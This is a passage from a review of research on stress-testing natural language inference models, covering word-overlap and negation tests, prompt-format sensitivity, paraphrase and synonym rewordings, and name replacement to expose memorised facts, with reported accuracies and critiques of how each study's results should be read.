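| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

The first two models are half a point apart on the benchmark, but 11 points apart on word overlap and 17 on spelling, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model handles these changes. The comparison slightly disadvantages Nie and Bansal's model, because its errors guided the design of the tests. Chen's encoder builds its word representations partly from letters, which probably explains why misspellings lowered its score less.

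On the antonym set, both encoders scored well below the 33% expected from guessing. Across the six models Naik and colleagues tested, about 86% of the errors on this set were wrong predictions of "entailment", so the models seem to have followed the opposite rule, that many shared words mean entailment.

The three later classifiers, all pre-trained on large amounts of text, lost only two or three points on the length test and five to seven on the spelling test. But they still lost 18 to 31 points on the word overlap and negation tests.

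In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced ANLI, adding ANLI examples to RoBERTa's training data barely changed its accuracy on word overlap (from 67.9% to 67.4%) and negation (from 61.9% to 62.2%). The paper nevertheless lists both among the tests that ANLI training particularly helps. The numbers set supports that claim better, since accuracy there rose from 62.1% to 80.6%.

Researchers have also tested prompted language models on a combination of several of these tests. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) put eight worked examples in the prompt and got 62.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 58.8% for Llama 2 70B. Honda and Oka (2025) used the same set-up in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* and got 78.3% for GPT-4o and 84.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's score rose to 82.4%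 when it had to write a possible reason for each of the three labels before choosing one.

It's hard to say how much of the remaining error is due to the added text, because neither paper scores the same items without it. GPT-4o's 78.3% is only about three points below the 81.5% that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured for it on ordinary MultiNLI, but they used a different prompt without examples. Good results on the other tests could also obscure a large drop on one test in the pooled score.

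### Shortcut or unfamiliar text?

"And true is true" is odd English that hardly ever occurs in training data, and adding it to the hypothesis lowers lexical overlap with the premise. A model may therefore fail because it treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, or because the strange phrase affects its prediction in some other way.

The types of error help to distinguish these explanations, because the overlap rule should produce false "neutral" answers. The accuracies and error shares in Naik and colleagues' paper imply that, for Chen's encoder, false neutrals rose from about 9% of all items to 35% on the word overlap test, while other errors fell from 18% to 6%. For Nie and Bansal's encoder, false neutrals rose from 9% to 23%, but other errors rose almost as much, from 17% to 30%. The overlap rule can therefore explain the whole decline in accuracy for Chen's encoder, but only about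 half of the decline for Nie and Bansal's.

In the negation test, models again made more false "neutral" predictions, but not more false "contradiction" predictions, which Naik and colleagues had expected the added "not" to cause. They concluded that the loss of word overlap mattered more than the negation. The word overlap test is a rough control, because it adds a similar phrase without "not". All six models did worse with the "not", but only by three to ten points, compared with total falls of 19 to 35 points from their benchmark scores. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on the negation set would have wrongly attributed most of the drop to the negation.

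*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) found that models trained on translated inference pairs relied less on word overlap and negation words in these tests. It suggests that translating the premise and hypothesis separately makes them share fewer words, so overlap becomes a less useful cue. This fits the view that models learn the shortcut from their training data.

Aspillaga and colleagues' results fit the overlap rule less well. They added the tautology to the hypothesis between one and five times. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further copy and almost returned to its original level. Extra copies can't increase the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, so the rule can't explain the recovery. Perhaps repetition makes the phrase easier to recognise as noise.

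RoBERTa's errors on the word overlap test are even harder to explain by low overlap. Its accuracy was close to BERT's, but 89% of its errors were neutral pairs that it labelled "entailment", whereas most of BERT's and XLNet's errors were entailments that they labelled "neutral".

Liu and colleagues took a different approach, which they call inoculation: they trained a model further on a few items from a stress test and checked whether it recovered. They blamed a gap in the training data if the model recovered without getting worse on the original benchmark, and a weakness of the model if it didn't recover. For the ESIM classifier, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the performance gap on the word overlap and negation tests. Extra training barely helped with spelling or length, although ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on length to begin with. On numbers, the performance gap closed completely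 but benchmark accuracy fell, probably because the model had learned rules that work only on the numbers test.

An experiment by Naik and colleagues is a reason for caution about the quick recoveries. They retrained two models, one of them a simple baseline, on the original data plus a copy of every example with "and false is not true" added. The baseline's score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it scored only 49.0% when the test used a new tautology, "green is not red". It had learned to ignore one particular phrase, and ESIM may have done the same. Inoculation would be more informative if testers trained with one tautology and tested with another.

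A more direct way to separate the two explanations is to vary where the phrase goes:

| "and true is true" added to | If the model follows the overlap rule | If odd text disturbs the model |
|---|---|---|
| hypothesis only | more false neutrals | more errors |
| premise only | no change | more errors |
| both sentences | no change | more errors |

The published tests cover the first two rows. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa did much worse in the first and hardly changed in the second. This pattern fits the overlap rule, but the models may instead be more easily disturbed by odd text in the hypothesis than in the premise. The third row would help to decide between these explanations, because its hypothesis is still odd but all the added words also occur in the premise. XLNet's recovery and RoBERTa's reversed errors are also unexplained, so the large falls on these tests are good evidence that the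 models are fragile but much weaker evidence that they use any particular shortcut.

### The prompt as part of the test

Prompting a language model adds another source of irrelevant variation, because the tester has to choose an instruction, the words that stand for the labels, the order of the two sentences and the order of the answer options.

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick tested how much the instruction matters, using more than 30 templates they wrote for presenting RTE pairs. Some templates described the task properly, for example by putting "Are we justified in saying that" before the hypothesis. Misleading templates gave a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes, and empty templates only joined the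 two sentences.

Models, including GPT-3, learned as fast from a few labelled examples with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. They did much worse with empty templates. Most of the models were actually trained on the examples, up to 256 of them, which could teach the task regardless of the template's wording.

Without examples, T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed the template would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when a remark about Middle English replaced the instruction. Webson and Pavlick doubted that a person could do as well, and took the results as evidence that models don't use instructions the way people do.

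Two years later, they and two colleagues tested people as well, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They collected 597 responses from online workers, each of whom saw a single test item before the control questions. For the misleading templates, they chose sentence pairs for which the instructed task and natural language inference had opposite answers, so an answer showed which task the person or model was doing.

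Workers who saw an irrelevant instruction mostly judged the inference anyway. With the one about Middle English, they scored 79%, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. A model's correct answer after an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. When the instruction was misleading, people followed it, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge the inference instead. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its behaviour varied a lot between templates.

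Label words had a larger effect than instructions in the 2021 experiments. When trained on 32 examples, ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher with "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment than with the two words reversed. Reversed labels are confusing, so that gap is reasonable, but models also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", which is less reasonable. A smaller version of T0 even learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

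Honda and Oka ran a similar test on a stronger model. They replaced GPT-4o's label words on ANLI with arbitrary codes (A4, B6 and 7X) and explained the codes in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.1% on the first round, from 61.1% to 57.9% on the second and from 61.6% to 57.8% on the third. Even these small falls may be due to the explanation rather than the codes. It told the model to choose 7X, the code for neutral, if the two sentences were "unrelated", but the sentences in neutral pairs are often closely related.

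Their results also show how much the choice of worked examples can matter. On the pooled stress tests, GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across four random draws, each with its own test items and eight worked examples. A difference of two or three points between models therefore means little if each model was tested on only one such draw.

### Layout, option order and example order

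Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) made formatting a research subject of its own in a paper subtitled "How I learned to start worrying about prompt formatting". *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) describes their method, FormatSpread, as scoring a model on prompt variants that all have the same meaning. This produces a range of scores instead of a single one.

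Most measurements of this kind come from tasks other than inference. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which the phrasing and choice of labels changed performance by up to 30%. *Order Matters* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that reordering the worked examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of points. More recent models with room for hundreds of examples seem much less sensitive to their order.

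Defining the labels in a prompt may also reduce sensitivity to format changes. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) compared four methods that write prompts automatically and varied whether hyphens, numbers or letters preceded the labels. The only method notably sensitive to this was the one whose prompts listed the labels without defining them.

In experiments on the ARC question set, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that small template changes left simple patterns inside the models mostly stable but disturbed complex ones. If the same is true of inference, a bad format could damage a model's reasoning but not its response to simple cues, making the model look more dependent on shortcuts than it usually is.

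### Separating format effects from inference errors

A preference for one answer word, like Muse Glimmer's on MultiNLI, can look exactly like a shortcut. A model that leans toward "entailment" will fail role-swapped items just as the overlap rule does. The following procedure can expose such a bias:

1. Write several formats before running any of them, as Webson and Pavlick did, and change one thing at a time: the instruction, the label words, the sentence order or the option order.
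2. Define the labels in the same way in every format. A new definition changes the task, as it did when Butnaru and colleagues explained the M-heuristic in their prompt.
3. Mark which sentence is the premise and which is the hypothesis. Otherwise, swapping their order may reverse the question, and an entailment need not hold in reverse.
4. Run every original item and every rewrite in every format, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
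5. Swap what the options stand for. If A meant entailment and B non-entailment, let A mean non-entailment and B entailment. A model that keeps answering A is responding to the letter or its position.
6. Replace both sentences with a placeholder and see which label the model prefers when there is nothing to judge.
7. Compare originals with rewrites within each format before averaging across formats. Repeat some runs unchanged, since answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't.

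Here are invented accuracies for two models that look identical in format A:

| Model | Format | Original | Role-swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| First | B | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Second | A | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| Second | B | 91% | 89% | 2 points |

Format B makes the first model worse at everything, but the gap between original and role-swapped items stays the same. Its trouble with the roles therefore doesn't depend on anything that differs between the two formats. The second model can tell the actor from the judge, but something about format A interferes with this. Reporting only format A would understate the second model's ability, while reporting only each model's best format would hide how easily its answers change. If the tester wants to use a single format, it is better to choose it using separate items and also report the results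 for the other formats.

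## Rewording the premise or hypothesis while keeping the meaning

Besides changing the format, testers can reword the premise or hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" becomes "The judge received a payment from the actor". Such items read more naturally than ones with "and true is true" added at the end, so a model's failure is harder to blame on strange text. But rewording can easily change the correct label, so testers spend most of their effort making sure it doesn't.

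Researchers have used three main procedures: replacing a single word, paraphrasing a whole sentence, and replacing the names of people, places and things.

### Replacing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word in each to make the hypothesis. For example, "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy", while "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar" if both sentences describe the same moment. This procedure makes new inference pairs, and only the synonym replacements keep the meaning. But it isolates whether the model knows how two words are related, which every paraphrase test depends on.

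The replacement words came from websites for learners of English and covered topics such as colours, countries and drinks. Every word had to occur in SNLI's training data, so that a model couldn't fail just because the word was new to it. Some replacements produced nonsense, as when "Jordan" became "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. To catch these, a program discarded any sentence in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia.

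Three crowdworkers then answered three yes/no questions about each pair: whether the sentences describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether it is ungrammatical. Glockner and colleagues dropped a pair if any worker found it ungrammatical, and labeled the rest using the majority answers to the other two questions. If the events differ, the pair is a contradiction. If they match, the pair is neutral when the hypothesis adds information and an entailment when it doesn't. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set.

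The classifiers, all trained on SNLI, found them much harder:

| Model | SNLI test set | One-word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Nie and Bansal | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |

KIM is a version of ESIM with added information from WordNet, a database of relations between words. A rule that only looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%.

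These totals are hard to interpret because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any score in the table. The results by word type are more useful. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right but only about 61% of the rest. The hypothesis repeats nearly all of the premise in every pair, so the overlap rule favours "entailment", which is right for synonyms and wrong for contradictions. ESIM could therefore have scored this well on synonyms without having learned any.

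Its accuracy on contradictions depended heavily on the topic. It got 96.1% of the colour pairs right, 21.0% of the ordinals (such as "fifth" and "16th") and 3.3% of the planets. Glockner and colleagues traced this to the training data. For each pair of words, they counted the training contradictions that had the original word in the premise and the replacement in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the word pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
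|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM seems to have learned individual word pairs but little of the general rule that a man in one country, such as Mexico, isn't in another, such as Peru. The table doesn't prove this, because common pairs may be easier for other reasons. A stronger test would add training examples for a random half of the rare pairs and check whether accuracy improved only on those. Even with access to WordNet, which contains the facts needed to label every planet pair, KIM got only 5% of them right.

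All four models predate classifiers pre-trained on large amounts of text, and that text contains far more word pairs than SNLI. On the antonym set of Naik and colleagues, which was built in much the same way, these newer classifiers scored roughly 50 to 60 points higher than the 2018 encoders. The 2018 results are therefore a poor guide to how well newer models handle word meaning.

A tester can reword an existing item by replacing a word with a synonym in one sentence or both, such as changing "paid" to "remunerated" in the judge and actor item. If the word changes only in the premise, overlap falls, and the overlap rule no longer gives "entailment". If it changes in both sentences, overlap is complete again. A model that fails only the one-sentence version may be following the overlap rule or may not have learned the word. Testing directly whether it treats "remunerated" and "paid" as synonyms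 would help distinguish these causes. A model that fails both versions probably has trouble with rare words in general.

### Paraphrasing the whole sentence

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, built a test set called PaRTE from the 2,400 test pairs of the first three RTE challenges. A language model wrote three paraphrases of every premise and every hypothesis, and most of them did not survive the checks:

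| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Generate three paraphrases per sentence | 14,400 sentences |
| Drop near-copies of the original | 2,449 sentences |
| Have crowdworkers check grammar and meaning | 1,350 sentences |
| Combine them into pairs | 1,178 reworded pairs |
| Drop pairs with a changed label | 1,126 reworded pairs |

Verma and colleagues identified near-copies using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two sentences share divided by the total number of distinct words in the two. They dropped paraphrases that scored above 0.75. An appendix describes the opposite rule, dropping those with 25% overlap or less, but that would defeat the stated aim of getting varied wording. Crowdworkers then rated how close each paraphrase was in meaning to the original, and a paraphrase needed more than 75 points out of 100 to be kept. In the final set, 402 pairs have a reworded premise,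 602 have a reworded hypothesis and 122 have both.

The last step removed 52 pairs that had passed the check on meaning even though rewording had changed the correct label. The usual measure in such tests is the flip rate, the share of items on which a model's answer changes after a label-preserving rewrite. If the 52 pairs had stayed in, a perfect model would have had a flip rate of 4.4% instead of zero.

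In the paper's first example, the paraphrase doesn't mean quite the same thing as the original premise. The cost of security at a G8 summit "is expected to top $150 million" in the original, but "will top $150 million" in the paraphrase. The original is a forecast, whereas the paraphrase states the outcome as fact. The label doesn't change here, because the hypothesis is only that more than $150 million will probably be spent, and both premises support that. But if the hypothesis were that the cost will exceed $150 million, a strict reader would label the original pair neutral and the reworded pair an entailment. As with "car" and "vehicle", whether the rewording preserves the label depends on the hypothesis.

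Verma and colleagues trained four classifiers on MultiNLI and prompted GPT-3 without examples. All answers counted as either "entailed" or "not entailed".

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.99% | 54.70% | 15.27% |
| BiLSTM | 51.59% | 51.24% | 16.69% |
| BERT | 72.11% | 72.55% | 9.50% |
| RoBERTa | 83.83% | 82.59% | 7.99% |
| GPT-3 | 80.90% | 79.12% | 10.12% |

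The bag-of-words model, which averages the words of each sentence and ignores their order, scored close to chance. So did the BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads the words in sequence.

Most of the changed answers don't affect overall accuracy because they cancel out. BERT gave a different answer to almost one item in ten, but its accuracy rose slightly because a few more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Judging from its figures, RoBERTa changed about 4.6% of its answers from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models and calls it an "illusion of stability".

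A more accurate model isn't always more consistent. GPT-3 was almost nine points more accurate than BERT but changed its answers after rewording slightly more often. The severity of an 8–10% rate is also hard to judge because there is no figure for how often people change their own answers on these pairs.

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed 12–14% of their answers when both the premise and the hypothesis were reworded, 3.6 to 5.0 points more than when only one was. Some increase is expected, because two rewordings give a model two chances to change its answer, and none of the rates doubled. The difference therefore isn't good evidence that double rewording is especially difficult. There were also only 122 such pairs, so five points is about six answers.

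The gap between answers that were originally right and those that were wrong is larger. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its right answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones, probably because many of the wrong answers were narrow decisions that a small change in wording could reverse. People may also disagree about the correct answers to some of the items.

### Rewordings that the tested model accepts

It is always possible to object that a paraphrase changed the meaning. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tried to get around this objection by letting the tested model judge the paraphrases. They used six classifiers fine-tuned on MultiNLI: BART, a smaller copy of it called DistilBART, RoBERTa and three sizes of DeBERTa. The procedure for each classifier was as follows:

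1. Keep only the items that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Have another language model, Flan-T5, rephrase the hypothesis.
3. Ask the classifier whether the original hypothesis entails the new one and whether the new one entails the original. Keep the rewording only if it answers "entailment" both times.
4. Repeat until there are five accepted rewordings.
5. Put each of them in place of the original hypothesis and see whether the label changes.

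For example, if a man has beads of perspiration on his brow, it follows that "Sweat built up upon his face". The reworded hypothesis, "The sweat had built up on his face", follows just as well.

The check in both directions covers all three labels. If the premise entails the original hypothesis, and the original entails the rewording, then the premise entails the rewording. If the premise contradicts the original, it also contradicts the rewording, because the rewording entails the original. If the premise leaves the original open, it also leaves the rewording open, since settling one would settle the other. A classifier that changes its answer has therefore made three judgements that can't all be right. PaRTE can't show this inconsistency, because a model that changes its answer there may just disagree with the crowdworkers about what the words mean.

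On MultiNLI, at least one of the five rewordings changed the answer for 12.9% of the items. That share averaged 23.7% across SNLI and ANLI, which the classifiers hadn't been trained on.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the six classifiers | Items with at least one changed answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87–91% | 12.9% |
| SNLI | 84–89% | 16.5% |
| ANLI, round one | 35–53% | 41.3% |
| ANLI, round two | 27–35% | 48.5% |
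| ANLI, round three | 27–39% | 48.2% |

These rates count a flip if any one of five answers changes, so they come out higher than PaRTE's rates for single rewordings. They aren't drops in accuracy, although Arakelyan and colleagues call them "performance degradations". Their test starts only from correct answers, so any change is for the worse, while many of the changes in PaRTE were improvements.

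The ANLI rates are particularly hard to interpret. On rounds two and three, the six classifiers averaged 32% and 33% accuracy, no better than guessing. Many of their original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so a changed answer often doesn't mean that a classifier failed on an inference it could previously make. ANLI also has too much influence on the 23.7% average, because Arakelyan and colleagues weighted each dataset by its full size, including the items that the classifiers got wrong, which were excluded from the test. Weighting by the items tested gives about 20%. The SNLI rate of 16.5% seems a fairer estimate of how the classifiers perform on unfamiliar data.

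They also report that more than half of the changes were to the opposite label, but their count includes every change from "neutral", which has no opposite. On MultiNLI, outright reversals were a minority of the changes. The answer changed for 13.4% of entailment items, but it changed to "contradiction" for only 2.8%. For contradiction items, the answer changed for 11.2% and became "entailment" for 3.7%.

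Using the tested model as a filter has weaknesses. A classifier that relies on word overlap will readily accept a bad paraphrase that has the same words. It might well treat "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" as equivalent, even though the roles are reversed. This is unlikely to have happened often, since two annotators judged 99% of a sample of 100 rewordings to be equivalent. The filter also removes any rewording that the classifier doesn't recognise as a paraphrase, so the test can't detect a model that fails to connect "payment" with "paid". Because each classifier filtered its own set of rewordings, the classifiers' rates aren't strictly comparable.

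The accepted rewordings were very close to the originals, sharing about 13 of 14 words on average on MultiNLI, so a large fall in overlap can't explain the changed answers. Some of these changes may have been on borderline items, because the classifiers were less confident about the rewordings that changed their answer. If entailment only means that the hypothesis is most likely true, a chain of likely steps can end in something less likely, and a borderline item may change label without a serious mistake. But this explanation is weak when the only change is from "upon his face" to "on his face".

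### Replacing names

Another way language models can get the right label without using the premise is by having memorized that the hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, has pairs of simple sentences that share the same two names or things. They used the pairs where entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but not the other way round. Half of the 1,784 test pairs are entailments.

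First they asked each model, without a premise, whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that could take the same kinds of names. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise changed from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas". This rewrite changes the correct label to "not entailed".

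When given random premises, all three models answered "entailment" about twice as often for hypotheses they had labeled true as for the others. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 41.3% and 18.8%. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so some of these answers were correct. But these cases would explain the gap only if they were heavily concentrated among the hypotheses the model had labeled true.

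Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

Replacing the names keeps the label but removes the remembered fact. McKenna and colleagues used a program to identify the type of each name, such as a place or a food, and replace the name with another of the same type. The types must match because a verb's meaning can depend on its object, as in "runs a company" and "runs a program". They made three versions: one with placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y"), one with names that are rare in news text, and one with common names. The table shows recall, the share of true entailments that the model accepted.

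| Names | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

When common names replaced the originals, GPT-3.5's recall fell by 37 points, but its precision, the share of its "entailment" answers that were right, rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Since half of the pairs are entailments, these figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted about 56% of the non-entailment pairs with the original names and only 25% with common names. Its overall accuracy therefore fell only from about 68% to 65%. The same calculation gives a fall of about four points for LLaMA and eight or nine for PaLM.

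With new names, the models mainly answered "entailment" less often, whether or not it was correct. This fits the idea that memory had biased them towards that answer regardless of the premise. A name-replacement test should therefore report errors on both entailment and non-entailment pairs, since recall alone greatly overstates how much performance drops.

It is less clear why common names lowered recall more than rare ones. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the more a model has read about something, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it. Alternatively, the new sentences with common names may be more obviously false. In one, Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples, and a model may still be relying on memory if it uses what it knows about Helsinki to reject this conclusion as untrue.

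McKenna and colleagues also divided the original pairs by whether memorized facts lead to the right label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that has only memorized who owns YouTube will label this pair correctly. If the sentences are reversed, a model that relies on having memorized the purchase will be wrong, because owning a company doesn't entail having bought it. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where memory helps and 10.8 where it misleads. LLaMA scored 65.5 and 8.1, and PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5.

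Memory explains only part of this gap, however. With placeholders for the names, GPT-3.5 classified only two of the hypotheses as true, so it had almost nothing to remember. It still scored 48 points higher on the pairs where memory had helped than on those where it had misled, so the two groups must differ in some other way that makes one harder. For LLaMA and PaLM, placeholders removed most of the gap, which is better evidence that memory was the cause.

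The remaining difference may come from how common the verbs are. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so a rarer verb in the premise than in the hypothesis is a rough sign of entailment, as with "sprint" and "run". When McKenna and colleagues combined random premises with placeholders, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if the premise's verb phrase was the rarer one. In synonym tests, too, replacing a word with a rarer one can change a model's answer through this cue alone.

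Name replacement had much less effect on ordinary inference pairs. On RTE 1, where sentences are longer and more varied, substituting common names lowered GPT-3.5's recall by 16 points, PaLM's by two and LLaMA's by one. Levy/Holt is useful for detecting the bias, but not for estimating how much it matters on other datasets. In a smaller test, GPT-4 also did worse where memory was misleading. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 85.1 where memory helped and 67.6 where it didn't. These scores were 14.8 and 5.6 points above the best that guessing could achieve.

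Later work has also looked for remedies. According to *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), researchers had reduced the same bias in other tasks by replacing names with type labels or adding examples that contradict known facts. For inference, the paper instead proposes having the model write several factual variants of the question and using its answers to them as extra evidence for the original.

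Other tests separate reasoning from memory by changing the facts or using new ones. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) cite Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), who found that language models were sensitive to surface changes in school mathematics problems, especially to new numbers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided memorised facts by using Wikipedia text too new for the models to have seen, and the models still got nearly all of the cue-free items right. Current models can therefore make easy inferences without remembering the answer, but this doesn't show how they behave when the premise conflicts with what they have memorised.

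### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, paraphrased inference pairs to test whether metaphors make inference harder. They had a language model, Command R+, rewrite metaphorical sentences from five datasets in literal language. For instance, "Her mind is a steel trap" became a sentence about a sharp mind and an excellent memory. They kept the original labels and tested seven open models, which had to decide whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise.

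Here are the results for the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B. Edit distance is the average number of single-character changes needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis, so a higher number means the two sentences are less alike.

| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Edit distance, metaphorical | Edit distance, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
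| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

Surprisingly, the model did worse on the literal versions. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect language models more than metaphor does. In most of the datasets, people had written the hypothesis by replacing a word or two of the premise, and paraphrasing removed this close match. Accuracy did fall most on the two datasets with the closest match.

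Other details fit this explanation less well. Meta4XNLI has by far the least similar sentences, partly because they are longer, but the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. On Fig-QA, all four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer improved by 1.5 to 7.3 points with literal sentences, so metaphor probably made those items harder for them.

Two of the errors that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute to lower overlap also contradict the overlap rule. In one, the premise is "And they felt it rising, rising", and the hypothesis has "the carpet" in place of "it". Qwen correctly answered that the hypothesis doesn't follow. After the paraphrase, which replaced most of the premise's words, it answered "entailment", even though less overlap should make that answer less likely under the rule. Perhaps a single changed word in two otherwise identical sentences is a useful sign that something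 is different, and the paraphrase hid it.

Another problem is that nobody checked the paraphrases before the test. One paraphrase changed a premise about a woman who had been Chanel's muse for seven years into one about a woman who had worked as a model. The NLI model then classified "She was Chanel's muse" as not following from the premise, which is correct but counted as an error because the label hadn't been updated. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found errors of this kind afterwards and acknowledge that such paraphrases need thorough human checking, but they don't say how many they found. PaRTE still had label changes in 4% of its pairs after two rounds of filtering, so an unfiltered set may have considerably more. Without new labels, we can't tell how much of the seven-point drop on IMPLI comes from model errors.

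Kostić and colleagues tested a larger and more recent group of 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and AMEGA (medical cases). None of these is a natural language inference dataset, but the study is relevant here because it separates changes of wording from changes of structure. For the lexical version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as active to passive, and Llama made the change while keeping the words.

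Replacing words with synonyms lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by only 1.6. The same two changes lowered average F1 on SQuAD by 3.4 and 2.7 points, and average scores on AMEGA by 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50, respectively. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that language models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar.

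An example from Kostić and colleagues casts some doubt on their MMLU result. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The lexical version changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and changed "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, so a psychology student could also fail to recognise the reworded ones. Kostić and colleagues instructed Llama to keep technical terms, but they report no human check of whether it did.

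If the synonyms had made some of the questions unanswerable, all the good models should have lost a similar number of points. The losses were roughly similar, at 7.6 to 10.2 points for every model with an original score above 60%, and the ranking of these models hardly changed. On SQuAD, where Llama had to leave the answer unaltered, synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than new sentence structures did. Neither result proves that the questions were faulty, but a real weakness in handling synonyms would probably have varied more from model to model.

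The same problem affects Kostić and colleagues' claim about model size. They found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84) and present this as evidence that scale doesn't make models more robust. But the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about the same as guessing among four options, and fell by less than a point. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less. *RoParQ* (2025) also reports that larger models are usually more consistent across paraphrased questions, though gaps remain.

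## Keeping the words and changing the sentence structure

A model may fail on a reworded sentence only because it hasn't learned the new words. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the words and changing how they are arranged, as in the role-swapped version of the judge and actor item. The hypothesis then uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it.

This is the strongest test of the overlap rule, because a model that follows the rule should get nearly all such pairs wrong, while one that guesses should get some right. The pairs also contain no rare words or odd phrases that could explain the errors.

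### Comparisons in a different order

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, built such a test from comparisons. For the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", they had three types of hypothesis, with 14,670 pairs of each type:

| Type | Entailment | Contradiction | InferSent's accuracy |
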